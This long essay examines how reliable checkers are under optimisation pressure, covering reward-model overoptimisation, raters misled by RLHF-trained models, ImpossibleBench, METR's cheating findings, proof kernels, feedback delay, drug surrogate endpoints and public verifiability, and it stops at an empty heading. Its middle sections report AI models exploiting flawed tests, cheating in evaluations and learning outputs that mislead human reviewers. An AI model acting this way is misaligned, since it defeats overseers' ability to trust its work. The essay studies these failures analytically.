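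Optimists answer that nobody needs to judge every program. Someone who wants a program that halts can ask for one that obviously does, and reject anything unclear. Similarly, someone who needs a shelf to hold 20 kilos can ask for one that holds 60, instead of working out whether a flimsy one would fail at 19.9 or 20.1.

This answer gives up completeness to keep soundness. For example, a checker could accept only programs without loops or recursion. All such programs halt, so the checker is sound. It also rejects many programs that halt, but this is acceptable if the producer can write a program that passes.

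The two sides are making claims with different quantifiers. The halting example proves that no checker V satisfies this condition:

- For every program y, V accepts y if and only if y halts.

The optimists need only a checker that satisfies two weaker conditions on a given task:

- For every output y, if V accepts y, then y is right.
- For some output y that the producer can find, V accepts y.

They still require the checker to reject every wrong output (soundness), but it now has to accept only some of the right outputs (completeness). To refute them, a sceptic would have to show that every checker practical to run for the task either accepts a wrong output or rejects all the right ones the producer can find, which the halting example doesn't do.

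It is often unclear whether the "some" condition holds. Any halting program satisfies someone who only wants a program that halts, but a company that needs payroll software also needs it to pay people correctly. Every correct version of that software may be hard for a reviewer to verify.

The "every" condition is the bigger worry if the checker is a person's sense of what is obvious. An output can look right and be wrong, especially if the producer chose it because it looks right. Optimists reply that a second party can point out the flaw, which is then easy to confirm. For instance, it is hard to tell whether software is secure, but anyone who finds a security hole can demonstrate it. Debate protocols rely on this idea. However, confirming individual flaws doesn't establish that none are left.

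Sceptics add that the lack of known counterexamples is weak evidence, because people would tend to miss flaws that are hard to confirm. Experiments can avoid this problem by using tasks with known answers, so that researchers can count how many wrong outputs a checker accepts before and after a producer optimises for acceptance.

### Reward models under pressure

Many developers train language models using a second model, called a reward model, that predicts which answers people will prefer. They train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. It can then serve as a checker that gives any answer a numerical score instead of a pass or a fail.

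Measuring how such a checker fails would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose "gold" scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs.

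The researchers then optimised against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. As they optimised harder, the proxy scores kept rising, but the gold scores rose and then fell.

The measure of pressure was the KL divergence, which is how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score from best-of-n is

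R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain is largest at d = α/2β. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The best choice is then d = 2, or about 148 answers, for a gain of 1. With 60,000 answers, d is 3.16 and the gain drops to 0.66, so the extra 59,852 answers have made the result worse. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

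Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxies becoming less reliable on answers unlike those they were trained on. Random noise in the proxy can't explain it. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy will, on average, score 2 points above average on the gold score. A higher proxy score would therefore still mean a better answer on average.

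Larger proxies and more training data both helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A stronger producer didn't worsen the results. The gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. But Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and considered neither model capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy. They warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

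Their formula for reinforcement learning, which replaces βd with β log d, also fits training methods that use no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found this with GPT-4 judging the answers, although another simple curve fitted about as well.

More recent work asks how much extra data would help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had them choose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. In their theory, the true gain can't exceed

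σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. When optimization pressure is low, K sets the limit and the possible gain grows with √K, as in the earlier experiments. When it is high, the data set the limit, and more pressure risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

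The data limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence is clearer that growth is slow than that it follows a particular formula. The pattern persisted when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

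In this experiment, the researchers used no human participants and trained no language model against the proxies. They only selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written. Both experiments measure an average over selected answers, which is a harder test than an average over ordinary answers. It isn't the worst case, though, because an answer that nobody sampled may fool the proxy more badly.

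### People as the checker

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human raters on two kinds of task with known answers. One was two-option questions about long passages, and the other was programming problems with thorough tests. They trained small language models (7 billion parameters) to score well with automatic stand-ins for human judgement. For the questions, they tried two stand-ins, one based on people's verdicts on similar answers and one based on general preferences between chatbot replies.

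They then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training, and both earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
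| Questions, task-specific stand-in | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general stand-in | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The second column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to harder problems. Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after training, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, the raters were wrong more often than they would have been by tossing a coin.

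Less effort by the raters doesn't explain this. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and ran slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, its outputs became more accurate and its errors misled raters far less often. So the cause was probably the imperfect reward rather than training itself.

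The models learned from the stand-ins and never had access to these raters, but what they learned worked on the raters too. For programming, the stand-in's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with a rater's, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two raters. Such close agreement on ordinary outputs would normally be a reason to trust an automatic checker, but it can also mean that the checker makes the same mistakes as the people it imitates.

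These results come from small models, two tasks and raters who had little time. A reviewer with a whole day might have caught most of the errors, but each verdict would have been much more expensive. The results still weaken the idea that a user can simply reject anything that isn't obviously right, because more of the wrong outputs seemed right after training.

### Coding tests that no correct program can pass

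Test suites apply fixed rules rather than the judgment of a reward model or rater. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often AI models write incorrect programs that pass them. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems, and changed the tests to contradict the task descriptions. In one case, the description implies an answer of 2 but the changed test requires 3. They instructed the models to follow the description and to stop and report any flawed test. Any program that follows the description fails the changed tests, so every pass is a false acceptance.

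GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value had changed, and 54% of those in which the tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench with one changed value, it passed 2.9%. These rates varied a great deal with the conditions:

| Change in conditions | Share of impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5: 92% → 1% |
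| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, SWE-bench | GPT-5: 66% → 54%; Claude Opus 4.1: 55% → 50% |
| Several submissions with feedback instead of one, SWE-bench | Average of all models: 33% → 38% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person, SWE-bench | GPT-5: 54% → 9%; o3: 49% → 12% |
| Hidden tests, SWE-bench | Close to zero |

In the first row, only the instructions changed. The tests and their s_max of 1 stayed the same, yet GPT-5's rate fell from nearly every task to nearly none. The instructions did not significantly affect scores on the original LiveCodeBench problems, so an audit that used only ordinary tasks would have missed the problem.

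Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original tasks, because models lost feedback they could have used legitimately. Allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised false acceptances by five points.

More capable models generally passed more of the impossible SWE-bench tasks, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 passed fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Capability may determine whether a model can get a wrong program accepted, while its training and instructions affect whether it tries. As a second check, language models read records of the attempts and detected 86–89% of these cases on LiveCodeBench, but only 42–65% on SWE-bench.

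A model can't pass an impossible task honestly, so these rates are probably much higher than they would be on sound tasks. But real benchmarks contain some nearly impossible tasks, such as those in SWE-bench Pro whose tests reject correct repairs. Zhong and colleagues give reason to fear that such false rejections lead to false acceptances, since a model that can't pass with a correct repair may look for an incorrect one that passes.

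### Three time horizons for one model

False acceptances can make a measurement almost useless. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

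The time horizon estimate depends on how METR scores the cheating attempts. If they count as failures, which is METR's standard practice, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards them, it is about 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours.

None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task without cheating, which may be false. Any cheating that METR didn't detect still counts as a success, so even the 11.3-hour estimate could be too high. Discarding the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes credits the model with tasks it didn't solve as intended, and gives an estimate well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

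METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions.

### Proof checkers and strong producers

A proof checker should be immune to this kind of pressure. If its kernel is correct, s_max is zero, and a producer can submit a billion attempts or train on every verdict without getting a false proof accepted. A kernel bug like those found in Coq raises s_max to 1.

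The answer depends on whether the kernel has such a bug and how hard it is to find. The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits described in 2026 shows that Lean lacked worst-case soundness before the patch. This single case doesn't establish a rate or show how many attempts a strong AI system would need to find the next bug. None of the experiments above tests whether a proof checker stays sound under optimisation, since Wilf and colleagues trained with Verus but didn't test its soundness. An informative experiment would reward a capable model for getting a kernel to accept false statements, and record how its success rate changed with the number of attempts. Until someone runs one, confidence in kernels under strong optimisation has to come mostly from their design and their record with ordinary users.

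Kernels should do better than reward models or raters. A kernel is small enough for experts to study closely, and a second, independently written kernel can check the same proof, so an invalid proof would have to exploit a bug in each. Once developers fix a bug, no producer can exploit it again, and anyone can rerun old proofs to find out which ones relied on it. Retraining a reward model only delays overoptimization. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting reinforcement learning into four rounds, with a newly trained proxy for each, lets d grow four times as large before the gold score starts to fall.

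A producer under pressure may not need a kernel bug, though, if it also writes the formal statement. As with the translated textbook theorems, a model that keeps revising a statement until it compiles can change its meaning, and even a perfect kernel wouldn't catch that. Changing the statement is probably much easier for a strong producer than breaking the kernel, so a person should finalize the statement before the producer starts work.

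## Records of time and money: checking cost and feedback delay

Running a proof through a second kernel takes some extra computer time, and the user gets the result as soon as the run ends. Other checks take longer, either because they need more work or because the facts aren't known yet. Suppose an audit of a company's accounts takes 500 hours. One auditor would need about three months, but 20 auditors working eight-hour days could finish in just over three days. By contrast, a forecast that a city will have two million inhabitants in ten years' time can't be scored until then, however many scorers are hired. The scoring itself takes about a minute, because the scorer only has to look up one number.

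So the audit has a high checking cost and little feedback delay, while the forecast has a long delay and almost no checking cost. Neither is better on both properties. Real checks often involve both cost and delay. If the company's bank takes a week to confirm a balance, the audit can't be finished in three days, however many auditors work on it. The week counts as delay and the 500 hours as cost.

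### What a check costs compared with the work

Nearly all the human labour in a formal proof goes into producing it. A computer can replay the finished TimSort proof, for example, without human help. By contrast, programmers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues spent just over nine minutes checking each of the trained model's programs, and nearly half their verdicts were wrong. Forty hours spent preparing a Terminal Bench task comes to only 2.4 minutes per attempt if the check runs on 1,000 attempts.

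Wei quotes Brandolini's law, the adage that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it, though the factor of ten is rhetorical rather than measured. A checker can often reject a wrong answer without fully refuting it, by testing a simple condition that every right answer must meet. For example, 4 × 28 + 15 must end in 7, because 4 × 8 ends in 2 and 2 + 5 is 7. A checker can therefore reject 138 by looking at its last digit, but this test doesn't rule out 137, which is also wrong.

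Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, list the cheap checks available in eight domains. These are six of them:

| Problem | Cheap check | Work needed | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums and products | Last digit | The same calculation on last digits only | Those off by a multiple of 10 |
| Linear equations | Put the answer into the equations | One evaluation of the equations | None, if there is only one solution |
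| Logical constraints | Test each constraint | Proportional to the number of constraints | None |
| Physical systems | Sign fixed by the laws of physics | One comparison | Any with the right sign |
| Reverse complement of a DNA sequence | Length and number of each base | Proportional to the length | Right letters in the wrong order |
| Genotypes in a family tree | Whether each inheritance fits the observed traits | Proportional to the size of the tree | None |

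Kawada and Kellis call these checks sound because they reject only wrong answers, again swapping the usual terms. In ordinary usage, all of these checks are complete, and they differ in soundness.

A check can take little computation and still be sound. Substituting an answer into 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns catches every wrong answer and takes a million multiplications, while solving the equations by elimination, the usual method, takes about 333 million.

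Other quick checks miss the mistakes people are most likely to make. To find the reverse complement of AAGC, a biologist swaps A with T and G with C, which gives TTCG, and then reverses the order, which gives GCTT. Someone who forgets to reverse it gets TTCG, which passes the check because it has the right length and letters. The last-digit check would catch nine in ten wrong answers if their last digits were random, but it catches no mistakes in carrying to the tens column. Some problems have no last-digit check. For example, 84 ÷ 4 and 64 ÷ 4 have the same last digits, but the answers are 21 and 16.

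A check that takes little effort is also useless if nobody acts on the result. In over ten million trials with 12 language models, Kawada and Kellis asked a model to judge a proposed answer, then separately gave it the same answer as a suggestion while it solved the problem. On problems with logical constraints, models adopted 93–100% of the suggestions they had correctly rejected as judges. Correct rejections made the most difference where checking took the least effort, so effort mattered, but performing a check and using its result were clearly separate abilities.

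### A formula that multiplies wage by delay

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu set the cost of verifying a task at

c = w(S) · t / S

where w is the expert's wage, t is the feedback delay, and S is the expert's experience. The delay is the time until the truth about an outcome shows, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for an investment in a new company. Experience divides the cost because an expert can anticipate an outcome without waiting for it. But experienced people also charge more. If one expert has twice another's experience and three times the wage, the cost rises by 50%.

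Catalini, Hui and Wu multiply the expert's wage by the delay, even though nobody pays the expert to wait, because the expert is liable for an undetected error until the outcome is known. They conclude that checking work with a long delay can be prohibitively expensive even when it takes little labour. For example, a partner in an investment firm may approve a deal in an afternoon but has to answer for it for years.

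For the ten-year forecast, suppose the expert earns $100 an hour, works 2,000 hours a year, and has an S of 1. The formula gives a cost of $2 million, but scoring the forecast takes one minute, which costs $1.67.

The formula also has no term for the amount of work, as the audit shows. The audit's labour costs $50,000 however many people share it. If t is the length of the audit, the formula gives $50,000 for one auditor but only $2,500 for 20, because they finish in a twentieth of the time. If t is instead the time until a false entry would come to light by itself, say two years, the formula gives $400,000, and the 500 hours don't affect the result.

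Liability is a real cost, but the formula doesn't price it well. A ten-year forecast that settles a bet in a pub has the same t as one that decides the height of a dam, and the same expert could score both. What differs is how much an error would cost. The investment partner can also be liable for 20 deals at once, without forgoing ten years' wages for each. A better formula would add the two costs:

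c = w(S) · h / S + r · t

Here h is the number of hours the check would take someone with an S of 1, and r is the yearly price of carrying the risk. For the pub bet, r is close to zero and the check costs $1.67. For the dam, r could push the total above $2 million. The delay still needs a separate entry, because even someone who bears no liability has to wait.

This affects which tasks count as verifiable. Catalini, Hui and Wu count a task as verifiable only if c is below some budget. With a budget of $100,000, their formula excludes every ten-year forecast. That seems right for someone who must act on the forecast today, but wrong for a foundation that wants to know in ten years which of its forecasters were good.

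### When experience can stand in for waiting

Dividing by S assumes that experts can learn to anticipate the verdict, which depends partly on the feedback they have had. Didau (2015), in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, describes Robin Hogarth's distinction between kind domains, which give accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked ones, where feedback is absent or biased. A meteorologist works in a kind domain because the next day's weather shows whether the forecast was right. Hogarth's example of a wicked domain is the emergency room, presumably because doctors there often don't find out what happens to patients after they leave.

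Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, ask when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They had expected to disagree, since Kahneman had mostly studied errors of judgement and Klein the successes of experts such as firefighters. But they agreed that trustworthy intuition requires reliable cues to what will happen, long practice, and rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet all three conditions. Some recognised life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how.

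Rapid feedback isn't enough by itself. A trader soon sees whether a share has gone up, but Kahneman and Klein wouldn't trust the trader's intuition, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Prompt feedback can also mislead. One early 20th-century physician often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

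Long-term political forecasting has few reliable cues and slow feedback. Philip Tetlock's long study found that experienced experts' long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because history is too complex. That may be true, but the experts had also seen few of their long-term forecasts come due, so the study doesn't show how much of their failure was due to slow feedback.

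For these experts, a higher S would not have shortened the wait. The formula's single S also leaves out differences among one person's skills. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that auditors are good with hard data, such as the money customers owe, but may be much worse with signs of fraud. Delayed feedback could be one reason, since an unpaid bill usually comes to light within months, while a fraud can stay hidden for years. If so, a long delay raises the cost of verification both through t and by preventing S from growing.

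Experts can feel confident even when their judgments are inaccurate. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt as strongly as before that he understood each candidate.

### What delay does to a learner in theory

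Comparing nurses with political forecasters can't isolate the effect of delay because the two groups differ in too many other ways. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) isolate it mathematically in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*. Their learner makes a long series of choices and receives feedback on each one late. Its regret is the total reward of the best fixed strategy in hindsight minus the learner's total reward. The effect of delay on regret depends on where the outcomes come from.

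In the adversarial case, the outcomes can follow any pattern, including one designed to mislead the learner. Suppose it makes one forecast a day and gets each score 99 days later than it would without a delay. Joulani and colleagues run 100 copies of an ordinary learning algorithm in rotation, so that each copy has its last score before it forecasts again. No copy ever experiences a delay, but each learns from only one forecast in 100. If the ordinary algorithm's regret after n forecasts is at most f(n), a delay of τ forecasts gives

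regret ≤ (τ + 1) · f(n / (τ + 1))

For many algorithms, f(n) grows roughly as √n. If f(n) is exactly √n, the regret over 10,000 forecasts is at most 100 without delay. With the delay, the limit is 100 × √100, or 1,000, which is ten times as high.

In the stochastic case, each outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution, so an old score is as informative as a new one. The learner can store scores as they arrive and use them whenever it next considers the same choice. The regret is then at most

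regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ · Gᵢ

where Δᵢ is how much worse option i is than the best option on average, and Gᵢ is the expected value of the largest number of scores for option i that are outstanding at any time. With two forecasting methods, one of them worse by 0.1 per forecast, a delay of 99 adds at most 9.9. If the regret without delay were 100, the total would be about 110, and the extra 9.9 would not grow however long the learner continued.

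Both results are upper limits, and matching lower limits exist only when the learner sees what every option would have earned. Joulani and colleagues believe the contrast is real, but a learner that sees only the result of its own choice might do better than the adversarial formula suggests.

Daily weather is fairly close to the stochastic case, though the climate changes. Fraud is closer to the adversarial case, because fraudsters change their methods once auditors recognise them. An auditor who discovers a trick two years late may have learned to detect something nobody does any more. Late feedback is therefore likely to do more harm when the producer is trying to pass the check.

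These formulas measure delay by the number of choices made while waiting for feedback, not by length of time. Someone who makes a ten-year forecast every day is waiting for about 3,650 scores when the first one arrives. Someone who makes one every ten years waits for one score at a time but gets four in a 40-year career, which is too few to learn much from. More money can buy more forecasts at once, but the first score still takes ten years to arrive.

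### Faster verdicts on cancer drugs

A checker that can't wait for the outcome can measure an earlier sign, though this covers less of the goal. Cancer patients mostly want to live longer or feel better. A trial may need years to show whether a drug achieves this, but tumours can shrink much sooner. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate endpoint, an early measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The manufacturer then has to run a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. Otherwise, the drug may lose its approval for that use.

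*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers all 166 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them to full approval, 30 had been withdrawn, and 34 were still pending. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8. In 86 of the 102 converted cases, the main measure in the original trial was the share of patients whose tumours responded, and in only one was it survival.

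How often the surrogate turned out to be right depends on what counts as confirmation:

| Measure of success | Uses included | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion to regular approval | All 166 (Tibau and colleagues) | 61% |
| Conversion to regular approval | The 132 already converted or withdrawn (Tibau and colleagues) | 77% |
| Clinical benefit in later trials | 46 with more than five years of follow-up (another study) | 43% |
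| Longer survival in the confirmatory trial | The 102 converted (Tibau and colleagues) | 33% |

The 43% comes from a study cited in *The therapeutic futility paradox*, an article about lawsuits over cancer drugs in Ecuador. The 77% may be too high a prediction for the remaining 34 uses because the best drugs tend to convert first. Drugs whose trials showed longer survival converted after a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the others.

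The 33% is probably too low as a measure of benefit. A trial can miss a real gain in survival, for instance if patients in the comparison group later switch to the new drug. Some drugs also improve patients' lives without lengthening them. On a European scale that combines survival, side effects and quality of life, 46 of the 98 confirmatory trials that could be rated showed a high benefit and 23 a low one.

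The faster check was wrong for some patients. The FDA approved olaparib for one form of ovarian cancer in 2014 after a study of 137 patients that had no comparison group. According to *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review*, the drug had a negative effect on survival in a later trial that compared it with chemotherapy in 266 patients. The manufacturer then withdrew it for that use.

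Money or better planning could have removed some of the three years, so that part is not feedback delay in the strict sense. Conversion took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already under way at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it wasn't. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require an earlier start. Enrolling more patients can also shorten the delay. If a trial needs 200 deaths to compare two treatments and about 2% of patients die each month, 1,000 patients take about 11 months and 2,000 take about five. But measuring five-year survival takes five years, however many patients enroll.

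The fuller check may also never happen. The FDA accepts surrogates for some regular approvals too, without requiring a further trial. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* cites a review of cancer drugs approved from 2008 to 2012, which found that 67% of approvals rested on a surrogate. After 4.5 years on the market, 86% of these still had an unknown effect on survival or had failed to show a gain.

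### Training on forecasts that have already come due

Developers who want to train an AI system to forecast can avoid waiting for outcomes by using questions whose answers are already known. They give the model only information from before the answer came out, ask for a probability, and score it at once. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) did this with 10,000 real yes-or-no questions and 90,000 synthetic ones, along with news articles published before each prediction date. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The best system, which combined seven training runs, scored 0.190 and beat much larger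 models.

Later work has used more varied questions and given the model more to do. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates questions from daily news and lets the model name an outcome instead of choosing from a list. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model makes four separate forecasts of each event. A forecast scores higher the more probability it gave to what happened, and training reinforces the forecasts that score above the average of the four.

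In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search the web during training, with filters to block anything published after a question's cutoff date. They used more than 2,100 questions from the betting site Polymarket. Training improved the model's calibration, the match between its probabilities and how often events happen, by 30–40%. The trained model scored slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 on a variant of the Brier score (0.254 against 0.256), but a gap that small on 265 questions doesn't establish which model forecasts better. It cost about 5% as much to run.

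This method removes the delay only for short forecasts. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains one model on 52,183 questions that all came due between August 2025 and February 2026. In its main question set, the median forecast horizon was 8 days in training and 6 in the final test. Old ten-year forecasts would be a poor substitute, because a language model has usually read about the outcomes. If a model's training text ends in January 2025, that text already covers the outcomes of most forecasts made in 2015. In October 2026, developers can fairly test that model only on events from the 21 months after its training text ends, however old the questions are.

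Using only resolved questions can also distort the sample. Suppose that in 2026 a developer collects questions such as "Will this minister resign before 2030?" The only ones resolved so far are those where the minister has already resigned, so a model trained on them would learn to predict resignation every time. Questions about what will be true on a fixed date avoid this problem, but the developer can use them only after that date has passed.

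Accuracy over eight days is therefore a surrogate for accuracy over ten years. It may be a poor one, since Kahneman and Klein found that professionals with good feedback on short-term judgements can become overconfident about long-term ones. Developers could test whether accuracy over a week carries over to a year by using events from after a model's training text ends. A ten-year test would need either a model trained on no text from the past decade or a ten-year wait.

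## Comparisons between checkers: expertise, access and public verifiability

No one can score a ten-year forecast until the ten years have passed. Other obstacles depend on who is checking. A checker can lack knowledge, access, or a way to show the result to anyone else. Suppose a garage charges Anna for a new gearbox. She doesn't know what a worn gearbox looks like. A friend who is a mechanic does, but can't tell whether the car needed a new one if the garage has scrapped the old one. And even if Anna and the garage owner both know that the old gearbox was fine, she may be unable to prove it in court.

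### Knowledge, access and proof to others

In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson divided the qualities of goods by when a buyer can judge them. A buyer can judge the style of a dress before paying, but has to eat a tin of tuna to find out how it tastes. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which the buyer can't judge even after ordinary use. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether the appendix was diseased or healthy, so even a lasting recovery is no evidence that the operation was necessary.

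A credence good may be easy for someone other than the buyer to check. For example, a pathologist who examined a removed appendix could tell whether it was diseased. The buyer can pay for a second opinion, but then has to judge whether the second expert is competent and honest, which is another credence quality. The problem is worse if the same seller diagnoses the fault and sells the repair, since that seller profits from finding faults.

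A checker may also need information that isn't in the output. *Rethinking Verifiability*, an essay on training language models, distinguishes auxiliary from privileged information. Auxiliary information is anything people know how to work out from the task and the output, such as a record of what a program did on each test. It saves the checker work but, in principle, adds nothing about correctness that the task and output didn't already determine. Privileged information, such as the official answer to a competition problem, is anything people don't know how to work out from the task and the output.

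Whether checking an output takes expertise or access to information depends on the checker. A mathematician who can solve a problem doesn't need the official answer, while a teaching assistant who can't solve it can still mark final answers with the key. Access can therefore replace expertise, but sometimes a checker needs access regardless of expertise. Even an expert accountant can't confirm a company's bank balance without the bank's records.

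Developers often have an answer key that their users lack. During training, they can check a model's answers to old competition problems against the key. When a user later gives the model a new problem, there may be no key, and the same kind of output becomes much harder to check. Mathematics can therefore be verifiable for the developer but not for the user.

Economists call a fact observable but not verifiable if the parties to a contract know it but can't prove it to a court. Suppose a caterer serves cold soup at a wedding. The couple and the caterer can both tell without expertise or secret data, but the soup is gone by the time a judge hears the case, so a promise of a refund for cold soup is hard to enforce. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built much of the theory of incomplete contracts on such facts in the 1980s. If a contract can't depend on quality, it matters more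 who owns the equipment and who decides what to do when something unexpected happens.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected in 1999 that a contract can sometimes make the parties reveal what they know. For example, the parties could agree to report privately whether the soup was cold, and to each pay a fine if their reports differ. If each expects the other to tell the truth, neither gains by lying. But they also avoid the fine if both falsely report that the soup was hot. More complex contracts can rule out this false agreement, but only under strong assumptions about how rational the parties are and what they know about each other.

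### Checks that anyone can run

A mathematical check can also convince one person without giving them anything that would convince others. In the protocol for proving that two networks differ, 24 correct answers give the verifier good reason to believe the claim. But a record of the session convinces nobody else, because the verifier knew every secret coin toss and could have faked the prover's answers.

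Cryptographers distinguish publicly verifiable checks from designated-verifier checks, which convince only a chosen party. A digital signature is publicly verifiable because the signer makes it with a secret key and anyone can test it with the matching public key. With a message authentication code, the sender and the recipient share one secret key. The recipient can tell that the message came from the sender, but can't prove it to a judge, since the recipient could have made the same code.

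Markus Jakobsson, Kazue Sako and Russell Impagliazzo showed in 1996 how to get this effect on purpose. To convince only Bob, the prover proves the statement "either my claim is true or I know Bob's secret key". Bob knows that nobody else has his key, so he believes the claim. Other people don't, because Bob could have produced the proof himself.

A valid signature shows who signed a message but not whether the message is true. Luberisse (2025), in *Verification Cost Asymmetry in Cognitive Warfare*, acknowledges that this limit also applies to a scheme that would make the origin of information easy for trusted audiences to check and laborious for adversaries.

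The polynomial test for sorting shows how to make a private check public. If Alice picks x herself, Ben has no reason to trust her result, since she may have picked a value at which a wrong list passes. She could instead calculate x from the input and output with a hash function, which turns any text into a number that nobody can predict without running the function. Ben can then recalculate x and repeat the test. A producer who changes the output also changes x, so if x can take enough values, finding a wrong list that passes by trial and error is infeasible. Cryptographers call this method the Fiat–Shamir transformation, and many modern proof systems use it to replace the exchange of messages between prover and verifier.

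The hash has to cover everything the producer can alter. If it covered only the input, the producer would know x in advance and could choose a wrong list to fit it.

Real software has had this kind of bug. In *The Ouroboros of ZK*, Firsov and Livshits examine programs that check proofs on the Ethereum blockchain. A company processes a batch of transactions off the blockchain and posts a short proof that it did so correctly, which saves everyone else from repeating the work. In November 2023, auditors found that the hash in the checker for a system called Linea left out some relevant values, so a forged proof could pass. A 2021 bug in another implementation let an attacker forge a proof that all verifiers would accept.

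Thousands of people can run a public check, but if they all use the same program, a bug in it affects them all, and finding that bug takes expertise. Firsov and Livshits list four deployed checkers, which have between 948 and 1,835 lines of code, much of it very low-level. They propose proving one of these programs correct in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography. Users would then have to trust EasyCrypt and the translation of the program into its language. Firsov works for Matter Labs, which develops the checker they chose.

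### What non-experts can judge

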